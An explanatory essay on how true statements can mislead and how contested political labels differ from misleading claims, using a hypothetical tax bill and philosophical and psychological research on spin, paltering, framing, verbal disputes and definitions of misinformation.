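# Can an AI model tell misleading political spin from legitimate contested description?

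## What is political spin, and how can a true statement mislead?

Political spin is the slanted presentation of accurate material to favour one side. Governments, opposition parties, campaign groups and newspapers all produce it. The practice is as old as rhetoric, but Manson's *The Ethics of Spin* dates the word's present sense to the early 1980s. Spin differs from lying because its individual statements are true. It can still leave people believing something false, though sometimes it only gives them an emphasis the other side would not have chosen.

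People now bring this material to language models, AI systems trained on text that answer questions and write on request. A user might paste in a campaign leaflet and ask whether it is honest. To answer, the model has to distinguish misleading claims from contested characterizations, which can look alike. A misleading claim leads a reasonable reader to a false factual belief, even if every word in it is true. A contested characterization is a description that informed people accept or reject according to their values or their definition of a term. Calling such a description misleading takes a side in a political argument, while a model that treats a misleading claim as opinion helps to deceive someone.

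### One tax bill, five claims

In a hypothetical country of 100 households, ninety earn $50,000 a year and ten earn $1 million. A new tax bill saves each of the ninety $500 and each of the ten $30,000. The total saving is $345,000 (90 × $500 plus 10 × $30,000). The mean saving, which is the total divided by the number of households, is $3,450. The median saving, which is the middle value when the households are ranked by how much they save, is $500. The ten richest households receive $300,000 of the total, or about 87%.

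Here are five things that politicians might say about this bill.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It raises taxes on the middle class" | False | A $50,000 household pays $500 less |
| "Every household gets a cut" | True | The smallest saving is $500 |
| "The average household saves $3,450" | True of the mean, misleading about the typical household | Ninety households save $500 and nobody saves anything near $3,450 |
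| "Most of the money goes to the top tenth" | True and selective | The share is 87%, but the other ninety households save too |
| "It's a tax cut for the rich" | Contested | People can agree on all the figures and still disagree about the phrase |

It is obvious why the false claim misleads. The selective claim is also less of a problem than it might seem, because a reader who hears that "most" of the money goes to the top tenth will normally assume, correctly, that some of it goes elsewhere. "A tax cut for the rich" is harder to judge. Defenders of the phrase can point to the 87%, or to the fact that the saving is worth 3% of income to a rich household and 1% to the others. Critics can reply that nine out of ten beneficiaries are not rich. The two sides seem to disagree about what makes a tax cut "for" somebody, and more figures would not settle that. But a reader who takes the phrase to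 mean that *only* the rich get a cut is wrong about the facts, so even a contested label can mislead some readers.

### What a speaker says and what a speaker suggests

The claim about the average household is the purest case of a true statement creating a false belief. The standard account of how this works comes from the philosophy of language. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) distinguishes what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker "implicates". An implicature is, roughly, what a listener has to suppose to make sense of why the speaker said it. In one of Grice's examples, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has said nothing about whether it is open, but the remark would be pointless if it were shut, so the driver reasonably concludes that it is open,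 or at least may be.

The driver assumes cooperation. Grice held that people in conversation expect one another to give as much information as the purpose calls for, to say only what they believe and have evidence for, to be relevant and to be clear. He called these expectations maxims, and listeners use them to work out what a speaker must mean. The same assumption can mislead a voter who reads "The average household saves $3,450" on a leaflet. The voter wants to know roughly what the bill will do for an ordinary family and, assuming the writer is being cooperative, infers that such a family must save about $3,450. Each step is sensible, but the resulting figure is nearly seven times too high.

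A speaker who breaks a maxim quietly is, in Grice's phrase, "liable to mislead". Grice also described a tutor whose reference for a philosophy job mentions only the candidate's good English and regular attendance. The omission is so obvious that the reader gets the intended message, that the candidate is no good at philosophy. The leaflet, by contrast, works only if the voter does not notice that anything is missing.

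A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, because the truth of the words does not guarantee the truth of the implicature. For example, "The average household saves $3,450, though nine in ten save $500" is consistent. A reader can test a suspect claim by adding the missing fact and checking whether the sentence stays true while the conclusion people would draw from it no longer follows. Grice also noted that several explanations would often make sense of a remark, and that the list may be open-ended, so it can be indeterminate what exactly the speaker has implicated. Anyone who calls a claim misleading should therefore say which false belief it produces, and two fair-minded readers may disagree about which one that is.

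The philosopher Jennifer Saul uses the idea of "what is said" to distinguish lying from misleading. According to a review of her book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that people lie when they say something they believe to be false in a setting where they vouch for its truth, with exceptions for slips of the tongue, metaphor, hyperbole and irony. Her example is President Clinton's 1998 statement that "there is no improper relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. If the relationship was over by then, the present tense made the statement true, so it was not a lie, even though it misled listeners who concluded that there had never been a relationship.

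Saul also considered remarks with several acceptable readings, such as a nurse's "Dave's had enough", which doesn't specify enough of *what*. The speaker lies only if they believe every acceptable reading is false. Something similar seems right for the word "average". Many people take "the average household" to mean "the ordinary household", which makes the leaflet false, but it is true if "average" refers to the mean. By this standard, a writer who has the mean in mind is not lying.

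In *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, Saul tried to explain why so many people think misleading is better than lying, and argued that in general it is not. One defence of the common view is that the listener draws the inference and so shares responsibility for the false belief. Saul replied that a mugger is no less guilty because the victim walked through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found the analogy unconvincing, because a mugging victim need not do anything, whereas a misled listener has to form the belief. That difference is real, but it excuses the leaflet writer less than it might seem to. Manson points out that this sort of deception depends on other people following the norms of cooperative talk while the deceiver makes an exception for himself, and the voter was following those norms by reading the leaflet in the normal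 way. Edyvane (2015) observes in *The Ethics of Democratic Deceit* that the public is nonetheless usually more indulgent of politicians who spin than of those who lie outright.

Many speakers mislead without realizing it. *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (Saul, 2021), a talk for a United Nations statistics panel, describes a hypothetical health official who knows of a shortage of COVID-19 tests and truthfully announces that confirmed cases are falling. An official who wants people to think the disease is receding is misleading them deliberately. If the official never considered how people would take the announcement, Saul calls it negligent misleading. If the official carefully explained the shortage but somebody cut the explanation out of the clip, whoever cut it is at fault. In all three cases, the audience hears the same true sentence and forms the same false belief. A reader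 who has only the text, as a model usually does, cannot tell these cases apart. That is a good practical reason to define a misleading claim by what a reasonable reader comes to believe, regardless of what the speaker intended.

Spin is also hard to identify from the outside, where only the slant is visible. Manson's *Making Sense of Spin* (2012) defined it as selective claim-making with a promotional purpose, in which the speaker's own interpretation differs from the one they offer the public. By that standard, a press officer who honestly concludes from some crime figures that things are going well, and says so, is not spinning, but a colleague who went looking for good news and published the identical sentence is.

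### From true words to false beliefs

True statements most often mislead by omission. A half-truth, such as the official's remark about falling case numbers, is accurate but misleads because it leaves out something that matters. In Manson's invented crime statistics, assaults have risen by 2%, rape and murder have fallen by 2%, most other crimes have fallen by more, and the overall rate is down by 1%. The government says it is winning the war on crime, while the opposition says the streets are not safe and ministers have done nothing to stop the rise in violent crime. Someone who reads only the government's version may conclude that every kind of crime is down, and someone who reads only the opposition's may conclude that murder is up. Manson argues that such slogans are deceptive when the press agent intends these conclusions, and that they can work as promotion without them.

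Choosing which average to report is a more technical form of omission, and it works only when the distribution is lopsided. Had the ten rich households saved $1,000 each instead of $30,000, the mean would have been $550 and the median $500, so the choice would have made little difference. The mean of $3,450 is the right figure for someone who wants to know what the bill costs the treasury per household, and the median would mislead that person. Reporting an average misleads when the audience is asking a question that a different average answers.

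The choice of baseline year can even make a true statement support a false one. Suppose a $50,000 household paid $5,000 in tax four years ago and $6,000 last year, and will pay $5,500 under the new bill. "Middle-class families will pay more than they did four years ago" is then true. But in a debate about the bill, many listeners will take it to mean that the bill raises their taxes, the only flatly false claim in the table. Manson gives a real example from the British press of 23 April 2010, when new crime figures came out during an election campaign. The Guardian reported a 7% fall. The Times compared the figures with 1997, the year Labour came to power, and found them lower. The Daily Mail reported that violent crimes were up by 750 a week. Manson left open whether any of these headlines was misleading, and the headlines alone may not be enough to settle it.

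A true statement can also mislead by implying a cause. A politician who says "Hiring has risen since the tax cut" is only describing a sequence of events, but most people will hear an explanation. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, tested the far more guarded wording that scientists use. Participants who read that "X is associated with Y" tended to infer that Y causes X, but they tended to infer the reverse when they read that "X is associated with an increased risk of Y". If careful scientific language has this effect, a campaign slogan with "since" or "after" in it presumably does too, although the experiments did not test slogans.

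Sometimes few readers know the missing fact. After the 2020 US presidential election, people who believed that Joe Biden had stolen it pointed out that his precinct vote totals in key states broke Benford's law, a rule about how often each digit appears in certain sets of numbers. Investigators sometimes use the law to look for fraud. As Saul explains, the observation about the totals was true, and so was an expert's statement from 2006 that the test was worth taking seriously. But the law does not apply to the first digits of precinct totals, partly because precincts are so small. This can't be learned from the wording of either statement, so a person or machine judging the claim needs to know the relevant statistics.

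### Experiments on paltering

The best evidence on how well people can deceive with true statements comes from negotiations. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines "paltering" as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It distinguishes paltering from lying by commission (stating something false) and lying by omission (passively failing to correct a mistake). In its standard example, a seller whose sales have grown for ten years expects them to be flat next year but, when asked about next year, talks about the past ten years.

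In a face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played a landowner opposite a buyer the researchers had trained. The buyer meant to develop the land commercially, which made it far more valuable, and the owners knew to ask about the buyer's plans. Some buyers told the truth, and others lied and said they planned housing. The rest paltered, which means they misled the owners with true statements, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." Owners then stated the lowest price they would accept, and afterwards learned what the buyer had really intended.

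| Buyer's answer | Owners who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest acceptable price (mean) | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.46 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million | 2.32 |

The palter did not differ significantly from the lie on any of these measures. The experiment split 80 students into three groups, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between the two, but the gap between either form of deception and the truth was very large.

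People are more willing to palter, or mislead with true statements, than to lie. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people online to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. One version of the study offered a choice between telling the truth and lying. The other offered a choice between telling the truth and paltering about how smoothly the car drives and how well it had started in freezing weather. Lying gave an 80% chance of a sale, which earned a $1 bonus, compared with 60% for paltering and 30% for telling the truth. Even so, 71% of those who could palter did, while 55% of those who could lie did. Participants rated the palter as more ethical than the lie, at 4.05 against 2.12 on a seven-point scale.

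People on the receiving end are less forgiving. When 258 people considered the same evasive message about a car, those in the seller's role rated their own ethics at 3.42, while those in the buyer's role rated the seller's at 2.49. Context also affects these judgments. In another study, people who imagined paltering in reply to a direct question judged themselves more harshly than people who imagined volunteering the same words.

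Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives, of whom 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said the same of outright lies. This is the one result to treat with some care. As part of a wider check on work by Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records who gathered the data for each study in the paper. Three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data for the executive survey and for none of the other studies; the fourth does not know. The experiments above do not depend on the survey.

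A palter may well have less effect on voters than on a landowner with one buyer and one question, because voters also hear from the other side and many already distrust politicians. Political arguments also often lack a fact to check people's beliefs against. In the experiments, the buyer had a definite plan, and the researchers could check whether the owner had got it right. The same check works for "the average household saves $3,450", because researchers can ask people what they think a typical household saves. There may be no such question for "a tax cut for the rich".

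### Why framing is unavoidable

Omissions can deceive, but no speaker can include everything. Framing means choosing which aspects of a matter to stress and which words to use. Most researchers start from the definition Entman (1993) gave in *Framing*. To frame, he wrote, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. "Salient" means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience. Entman added that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes.

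In a well-known experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read that a disease would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same option was described as resulting in 400 deaths, only 22% chose it. A reader could work out either description from the other. The framing changed many participants' choices without requiring them to believe anything false, so evidence that a wording sways people does not by itself show that it misleads them.

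Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Psychology of Framing* that nobody can avoid framing, because there are always many ways to describe the same event and every message has to use one of them. They regard framing effects as a largely sensible response to messages that communicate different information. On this view, a listener who hears "saves 200" can reasonably take the speaker's choice of words as a hint, as Grice's cooperative listener would. This makes framing look much less sinister than it does in the usual accounts of manipulation.

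The tax bill can't be described without a frame either. In dollars, a rich household's tax cut is sixty times a poor household's ($30,000 against $500), but as a percentage of income it is only three times as large. A writer who gives both comparisons still has to put one first, and still leaves out what the lost revenue might have paid for. Since every description of the bill omits something, omission alone doesn't make a statement a half-truth. It is a half-truth only if the omission leaves a reasonable reader with a false belief about something that matters. Regulators and courts have their own tests for what is reasonable and what matters.

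An article can include facts from both sides and still convey one dominant frame. Entman argued that this can happen even when journalists follow all the rules of objective reporting, because a few scattered opposing facts do not give readers a second interpretation they can easily use. For example, an article headed "Tax cut for the rich passes" still presents the cut as a benefit for the rich, even if its ninth paragraph mentions the $500.

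### Three tasks for a model

These problems take different forms depending on what a user asks a model to do. To judge a claim such as the one about the average household, the model has to work out what readers would conclude and compare that with the facts. The claim's wording doesn't include the distribution of savings, so the model needs that information too. It also has to notice when a phrase such as "a tax cut for the rich" leaves no factual conclusion to check, and tell the user so instead of ruling the phrase true or false.

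Writing partisan text on request is a different task. A user who asks for a leaflet in favour of the bill wants the model to select and emphasise points that support it, so a leaflet that gave the opposition's case equal space would be a failure. But the people who receive the leaflet don't know what the user asked for, and they have no contact with the model. "Every household gets a cut" serves the user's purpose without misleading these readers, while "The average household saves $3,450" is more persuasive but gives them a false belief.

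The last task is description in the model's own voice, when a user asks what the bill does. The model has no politician to attribute a phrase to, and it determines which fact comes first. People also judge paltering most harshly in this situation, because the user has asked a direct question. If a user on $50,000 a year asks how much the bill will save them and the model replies that the average household saves $3,450, the reply is true, but the user will expect $2,950 more than they will get.

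## When is a disputed label a matter of values rather than fact?

People who agree on every figure in the tax bill can still argue about whether to call it "a tax cut for the rich". Sometimes an argument like this is only about words. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some word means, and he opens with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them, and a group of people argue about whether he has gone round the squirrel. He has been north, east, south and west of it, but never behind it. Once the group notices that "go round" can mean either thing, they have nothing left to argue about. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says the right response to a merely verbal dispute would be to declare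 it over.

Political arguments rarely end when someone distinguishes the senses of a disputed phrase. An opponent of the bill who learns that "for the rich" has several senses will still oppose it, and will probably keep using the phrase. Chalmers says a philosopher could clarify "torture" or "terrorism" by distinguishing senses, but people's attitudes to an act may change a great deal if their community counts it as torture, so it can matter which sense the community adopts.

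### Words that carry praise or blame

Oya (2021), in *Presentación. Las definiciones persuasivas según Charles L. Stevenson*, introduces and translates the 1938 essay in which the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described how speakers use persuasive definitions. Stevenson separated a word's conceptual meaning, which produces beliefs, from its emotive meaning, which stirs feelings. A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new conceptual meaning but keeps its emotive meaning, and so redirects what people admire or dislike. In his main example, an imaginary community first used "cultured" to mean widely read and versed in the arts, and over time the word became high praise. Then someone who cared more about imaginative sensitivity declared it the "true" meaning of culture. Anyone who accepted this definition would start to admire sensitive people more and well-read people less.

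Vague words are well suited to persuasive definition. *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, a dictionary entry from the French research laboratory ICAR, quotes Stevenson as saying that such definitions usually give a term "greater precision within the boundaries of its customary vagueness". "Rich" has no agreed threshold, so a politician who wants the tax bill to look modest can say that the *truly* rich own yachts and that a household on $1 million is merely comfortable. Stevenson regarded "true" and "real", used this way, as common signs of a persuasive definition.

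Some persuasive definitions are harder to spot, such as defining a "just" wage as the wage a worker would get from supply and demand in a perfectly competitive market. This sounds like economics, but it also attaches a word of praise to the results of competition. Aberdein (1998), in *Persuasive Definition*, describes persuasive definition as a "suspect form of moral argument", though Stevenson himself didn't think that identifying persuasion was the same as condemning it. Nineteenth-century critics who said that Alexander Pope was not a poet, for example, were withholding an honour, but they may also have been pointing out a real difference between Pope's work and Milton's. Stevenson also exempted definitions whose main purpose is to classify, provided that nobody presents them as the only legitimate way to do it. This exemption covers a statistician who writes "here, 'rich' means the top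 tenth by income", but not a campaigner who says that nobody below the top tenth is *really* rich.

Stevenson, an emotivist, thought that ethical judgments express feelings and do not describe facts. Oya points out that the account of persuasive definitions doesn't depend on this view. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, develop a related idea without the emotivism. In their example, two cooks, Oscar and Callie, have tasted the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and since "spicy" has no fixed threshold, each can be right by their own. But if they agree to call it spicy, Callie will have to stop adding spice. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a mostly unspoken argument about how best to use a word, which people conduct by using it in competing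 ways. Another of their cases is what should count as "rich" for tax purposes.

Plunkett and Sundell distinguish disputes about how a word should be used from disputes about how people already use it. "Rich" can give rise to both. A survey could establish what income most voters have in mind when they say "rich", but not what income *ought* to count as rich when a legislature sets a tax band. If Plunkett and Sundell are right, someone who says "this is a tax cut for the rich" and someone who denies it may both be speaking truly, and anyone who used a dictionary to mark one of them false would miss what the two disagree about.

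Marques's *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The tax bill seems to support this. The two sides could agree to call every household above $500,000 rich and still fight over the bill, and they could fight just as hard without using the word. Plunkett and Sundell partly answer this objection by separating what an exchange is about from why people have it. For example, a couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. Still, the argument about the word seems to be only one part of most political disputes, and often not the most important part.

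Philosophers call words like "torture" thick terms because they both describe and evaluate. Plunkett and Sundell give a rough definition on which both descriptive and evaluative criteria determine when a thick term applies. They note that the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen thinks only the descriptive criteria belong to the meaning. In politics, "a giveaway to the rich" is a good candidate for a thick term, since it describes money going to rich people and suggests that they have no claim to it. On either view, the description can be false regardless of the evaluation. If a bill raised taxes on the ten richest households, it would not be a giveaway to them, whatever anyone thought they deserved.

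### Concepts that stay contested

Some words have been in dispute for centuries, with intelligent people on every side. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that these disputes can be genuine even though no argument will ever settle them. He imagined a bowling championship with no points and no judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction, another on spin, and the title belongs to whichever team has played the game best. Supporters of every team call their own side "the champions", and they are competing partly over what good bowling is. Gallie thought that art, democracy, social justice and "a Christian life" work in much the same way. He gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

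1. It is appraisive, meaning that it credits somebody or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex.
3. People can describe its worth in rival ways, by ranking its parts in different orders of importance.
4. It is open to modification as circumstances change, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
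6. All sides derive their use from an original exemplar whose authority they accept.
7. It is at least plausible that the competition between them sustains or develops what was valuable in the exemplar.

Gallie added the last two conditions because the others would also fit people who are merely confused and talking about different things. In disputes about democracy, one side may care most about the majority's power to choose and remove governments, another about equal access to political office, and another about continuous participation by citizens. All three can appeal to the same long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Gallie set aside arguments about whether a particular country is democratic in practice, which can depend on facts such as whether officials counted the votes honestly.

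"A tax cut for the rich" does not meet Gallie's conditions, because it credits nobody with an achievement and there is no exemplary tax cut for the rich that both sides revere. "Fair", as in "a fair tax cut", comes much closer to meeting them. Gallie found two main conceptions of social justice, one based on rewarding merit and the other on cooperating to give everyone who takes part a worthwhile life. Someone who puts merit first might want the biggest taxpayers to get the most back, while someone who puts cooperation first might ask what the other ninety households need. So contested characterizations include more than Gallie's concepts, and I suspect many of them stay contested only because a threshold is vague or a comparison is missing.

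Even when a concept is essentially contested, some arguments about it are better than others. In Gallie's championship, a wavering supporter sees a rival team play superbly and changes sides. More committed supporters don't switch, but they can recognise that the performance counts in the rival's favour. Similarly, a half-hearted supporter of the tax bill might change sides because of the 87% figure, and a firm supporter could admit that the figure is awkward for their side.

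### The elimination test

Gallie saw some value in continuing to compete for a word. Chalmers usually recommends giving the word up, at least for the length of the argument. His "method of elimination" has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word, together with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about. That disagreement must be part of the original dispute, and it must not be verbal itself.
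3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and the two sides can argue about the new sentence. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

Chalmers offers a rough test for whether the new sentence is part of the original dispute. It is if agreeing that the sentence is true would lead reasonable people to accept the original claim, and agreeing that it is false would lead them to reject it. For instance, people arguing about a defendant without using the word "murderer" may still disagree about whether he used the knife. But without the word "planet", it is hard to find anything left to dispute about Pluto except how astronomers should use that word.

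When two sides define a disputed word differently, Chalmers replaces it with numbered versions, one for each definition, and asks whether the sides disagree about any of them. He calls this the subscript gambit.

Chalmers presents the method as a heuristic, not a definition of a verbal dispute. It also has to start from a disagreement between particular people, because two people may disagree only verbally about a sentence that others dispute on the facts. Nobody can therefore compile a list of contested phrases and accept every claim that contains one without checking it.

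Purely moral disagreements are an important exception. Suppose two people agree on everything about an act except whether it is right. If they ban the word "right", they will still disagree about whether people ought to do it. If they also ban "ought" and every other moral word, they will have no way to state their disagreement. Chalmers says they have then reached "bedrock", a disagreement so basic that no simpler terms would clarify it. He doesn't conclude that moral disputes are verbal.

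### "A tax cut for the rich" without the phrase

Applying the test to the tax bill means banning "for the rich" and near equivalents such as "favours the wealthy", which leaves several kinds of sentence.

| Restatement | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The ninety households on $50,000 get nothing | Factual | The bill's figures: false, since each saves $500 |
| The ten households on $1 million get most of the money | Factual | The bill's figures: true, at 87% |
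| The bill's authors wrote it to benefit those ten households | Factual | Evidence about the authors' intentions |
| The bill will eventually raise everyone's wages | Factual | Economic evidence, perhaps years later |
| A tax cut is "for" whoever gets most of the money | Definitional | A decision about how to use "for" |
| The ten households should not get this much | Evaluative | No figure alone; people must argue about fairness |

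The statements about intentions and wages show that a contested label can contain factual disputes that nobody can resolve quickly. A supporter who rejects the phrase because they expect the bill to stimulate investment and raise wages is making a prediction. It would be a mistake to treat that prediction as a value judgment just because the evidence isn't available yet.

The subscript gambit helps with the definitional part. If "for₁" means that a group gets most of the money, and "for₂" means that it makes up most of the beneficiaries, then the bill is for₁ the rich but not for₂ the rich. A more sympathetic definition, "for₃", compares a group's share of the cut with its share of the tax. Suppose that each of the ninety households paid $6,000 in tax last year and each of the ten paid $300,000. The ten then paid about 85% of the tax and will get 87% of the cut, so the bill is only just for₃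 the rich. People who accept all three results could still argue about which definition captures what "for" *really* means, but they would not be arguing about the bill.

They may still disagree about whether the bill is fair, and whether that was part of the original dispute depends on who was arguing. One supporter of the bill may resist calling it a "tax cut for the rich" because the phrase sounds like an accusation. She would probably accept the phrase if she came to think the bill unfair, so for her the dispute was partly about fairness. Another supporter may happily use the phrase and think the rich deserve a tax cut, in which case he agrees with a left-wing opponent about the label but not about whether the bill is fair.

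### A cut of 10 or an increase of 20?

Disputes about labels often depend on an unstated comparison. Suppose a programme costs 100 this year. Under current law, spending would rise to 130 next year, and a new bill would let it rise to 120. Opponents call this a cut of 10, and supporters call it an increase of 20. Without the words "cut" and "increase", opponents can say that spending will be 10 lower than under current law, supporters can say that it will be 20 higher than this year, and each side can accept the other's statement. As far as the totals go, the dispute is verbal, because the two sides use different baselines.

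Either description can mislead, though, depending on why spending was going to rise. Suppose the programme pays 100 people the same amount each, prices are stable, and the law would raise spending to 130 only because the number of recipients is about to reach 130. If they share 120 equally, each will get about 8% less than recipients get now. A recipient who hears "an increase of 20" will reasonably but wrongly expect to be no worse off.

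Now suppose that the number of recipients stays at 100, and that the bill raises each payment by 20% instead of the 30% due under current law. Here "a cut of 10" is the misleading description, because recipients who hear it may expect to get less than they do now. The totals are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the totals alone which description misleads.

A baseline seems legitimate when it fits the question the audience is asking. An official who has already budgeted 130 wants to know about the 10, while someone tracking the programme's size from year to year wants to know about the 20. If the audience includes both, the speaker can state the baseline. "A cut of 10 from the planned 130" is still a partisan choice of emphasis, but it is much less likely to mislead anyone about the total. The programme's recipients would still need the figure per person.

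Some baselines are more suspect. If a minister once proposed spending 150 and the proposal never became law, "a cut of 30" is correct against that proposal, but few listeners would guess the comparison. A party can also measure its opponents' bills against current law and its own against this year's spending. It can then call the same budget a cut when its opponents propose it and an increase when it proposes the budget itself. Each statement may be accurate, and a listener will notice the trick only by comparing them. Current law is also an imperfect baseline, because the 130 may be a forecast. If only 120 people turn out to need the programme, and each payment stays the same, current law would have cost 120 and the bill will have saved nothing.

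Values also affect the choice of label. Someone who thinks the law has promised recipients the full rise may see the bill as taking 10 away from them, while someone who thinks next year's budget is still open will see no loss. Even if both avoid the word "cut" and agree on every number, they will still disagree about what the government owes the recipients.

### Can any restatement be free of values?

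A sceptic could say that the elimination test only moves the slant from one word to another. Saying that a household "saves" $500 treats the money as the household's own, and someone who sees tax as a contribution to public services might prefer "contributes $500 less". Dividing the population into the top tenth and everyone else is also a choice.

All of this is true, but the test only requires language that these particular people can share, even if it isn't value-free. Supporters and opponents of the bill can both accept that each of the ninety households will pay $500 less and each of the ten will pay $30,000 less, even if they would stress different figures. If somebody objects to "saves", the parties can ban that word too. Chalmers recommends repeating the procedure until they find common ground. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that there is a privileged stopping point,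 rather than a web of related words with none more basic than the rest, but he thinks the method works either way. If the dispute comes down to "ought", the parties have learned that they are arguing about what the government should do.

I think this is a good reply, but a reader working alone has to guess what each side would accept. Someone who dislikes the phrase "a tax cut for the rich" may not think of the restatement that makes it true. It helps to write down the restatement each side would give of its own claim before judging either. The resulting common ground may still not be neutral, because the two sides may share assumptions that a third would reject.

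### Can a speaker hide a falsehood behind a contestable word?

The other, more practical objection is that dishonest speakers will take advantage if people learn to treat disputed labels as matters of value. Plunkett and Sundell contrast two definitions of torture. A United Nations definition covers the infliction of severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish, while a former US Justice Department definition required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. A spokesman with the narrow definition in mind could say "We do not torture prisoners" while interrogators are causing severe suffering that falls short of organ failure. If challenged, he could reply that people disagree about what torture is. That is true, but many of his listeners will have concluded that nobody was inflicting severe suffering.

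The best defence against this is the elimination test, in which the spokesman has to say what he is denying without using the word "torture". He might mean that no interrogator has caused severe suffering to get information, which is false, or that no interrogator has caused pain at the level of organ failure, which may be true. If a reasonable listener would have taken him to mean the first, his statement was misleading, even if philosophers can reasonably disagree about the word.

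Some claims are false on every ordinary reading. A bill that raised taxes on the ten richest households and cut them for everyone else would not be a tax cut for the rich under any of the definitions above, and a speaker could defend the phrase only by inventing a new definition. Cases are harder when listeners understand the same label differently, as when some hear "for the rich" as "only for the rich". The elimination test can produce the list of readings, but finding out which ones people adopt takes evidence about readers.

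## Should accurate but misleading claims count as misinformation?

Misinformation researchers disagree about whether a true statement can be misinformation. The narrow definition covers only false information, so a true statement never qualifies, however many people it misleads. *(Why) is misinformation a problem?* (Adams et al., 2023) cites several narrow definitions that refer to "false", "inaccurate" or "incorrect" information. The broad definition also includes misleading information. "The average household saves $3,450" is misinformation under the broad definition, but not under the narrow one if "average" refers to the mean.

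Both sides often argue about a January 2021 Chicago Tribune headline, "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine". The headline added that the CDC, a US public health agency, was investigating why. This was all true, and the story made clear that the authorities had not established a link. The Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024) recounts that the American Psychological Association cited the article as a prime example in a statement on health misinformation. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan did not think it useful to call the story misinformation, and complained that people want to "sweep up everything into this term".

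### The case for the broad definition

Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024), in *Defining Misinformation*, sort existing definitions by whether they test the truth of the content, its source, the publisher's intention, or the quality of the reasoning. They reject tests of source because respectable outlets sometimes mislead and unknown ones can be excellent, and tests of intention because outsiders can rarely do more than guess at it. Testing only for truth seems too narrow to them because they think misleading content is much more common than provable falsehood. They define misinformation as information that is "false or misleading, irrespective of intention or source".

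The practical argument for counting accurate but misleading claims as misinformation is that deceivers adapt. If only false statements count, a competent press officer can avoid the label by misleading people with true ones. In the paltering experiment, true statements misled landowners about as badly as lies did.

The definition also affects how big the problem looks. A 2020 paper in Science Advances estimated that fabricated news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet, and sceptics cite figures like this as evidence that alarm about misinformation is overblown. *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024) replies that misinformation is far from negligible under "reasonably inclusive definitions". Both sides may be right because they are counting different things, which also means that neither count can settle which definition is better.

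Roozenbeek and van der Linden use "misleading" broadly, to cover logical fallacies and known manipulation techniques as well as missing context. Since a bad argument can have a true conclusion, their definition includes some content that leaves nobody with a false belief. They also suggest that "Trump's racist policies have horribly devastated the USA" is lower-quality information than "Trump's policies have negatively impacted US race relations". But the calmer sentence makes a different claim, because it drops the accusation of racism, which is probably what supporters and opponents would be arguing about.

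Roozenbeek and van der Linden say that emotional language does not by itself make a headline misinformation. They also admit that they have no full definition of "misleading" and that some subjectivity is inevitable. They say reasonable people might disagree about the Tribune headline.

### What 150 experts chose

In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, Altay, Berriche and colleagues (2023) asked 150 academics who had worked on the subject to choose one of six definitions. Each defined misinformation as "false" information, "misleading" information or both, with or without the condition that people spread it unintentionally. The most popular definition was "false and misleading information", which 43% chose, and another 30% chose the same phrase with "spread unintentionally" added. In total, about 85% chose a definition that includes misleading information, while only 11% chose plain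 "false information".

Because the definition that 30% chose has a condition about intent, it excludes a leaflet about the average household if the writer knows that the figure will fool people. Many researchers would call that leaflet disinformation, which is false or misleading information spread deliberately. This distinction may be why only 75% of respondents counted lies as misinformation.

Large majorities also counted pseudoscience (85%), conspiracy theories (79%) and deepfakes (73%) as misinformation, and 77% excluded satire. Respondents split by discipline over the kinds of content closest to political spin.

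| Counted as misinformation by | Psychologists | Social scientists | Political scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 72% | 51% | 36% |
| Hyperpartisan headlines | 64% | 49% | 23% |
| Clickbait headlines | 54% | 57% | 22% |

The sample included too few political scientists to show that studying partisan argument has taught them to see it as normal. There were 22, so 23% is about five people, and the researchers recruited through literature searches, conferences, a mailing list and personal recommendations. Altay and colleagues add that some of the differences may be semantic, because psychologists and political scientists may not mean the same thing by "hyperpartisan".

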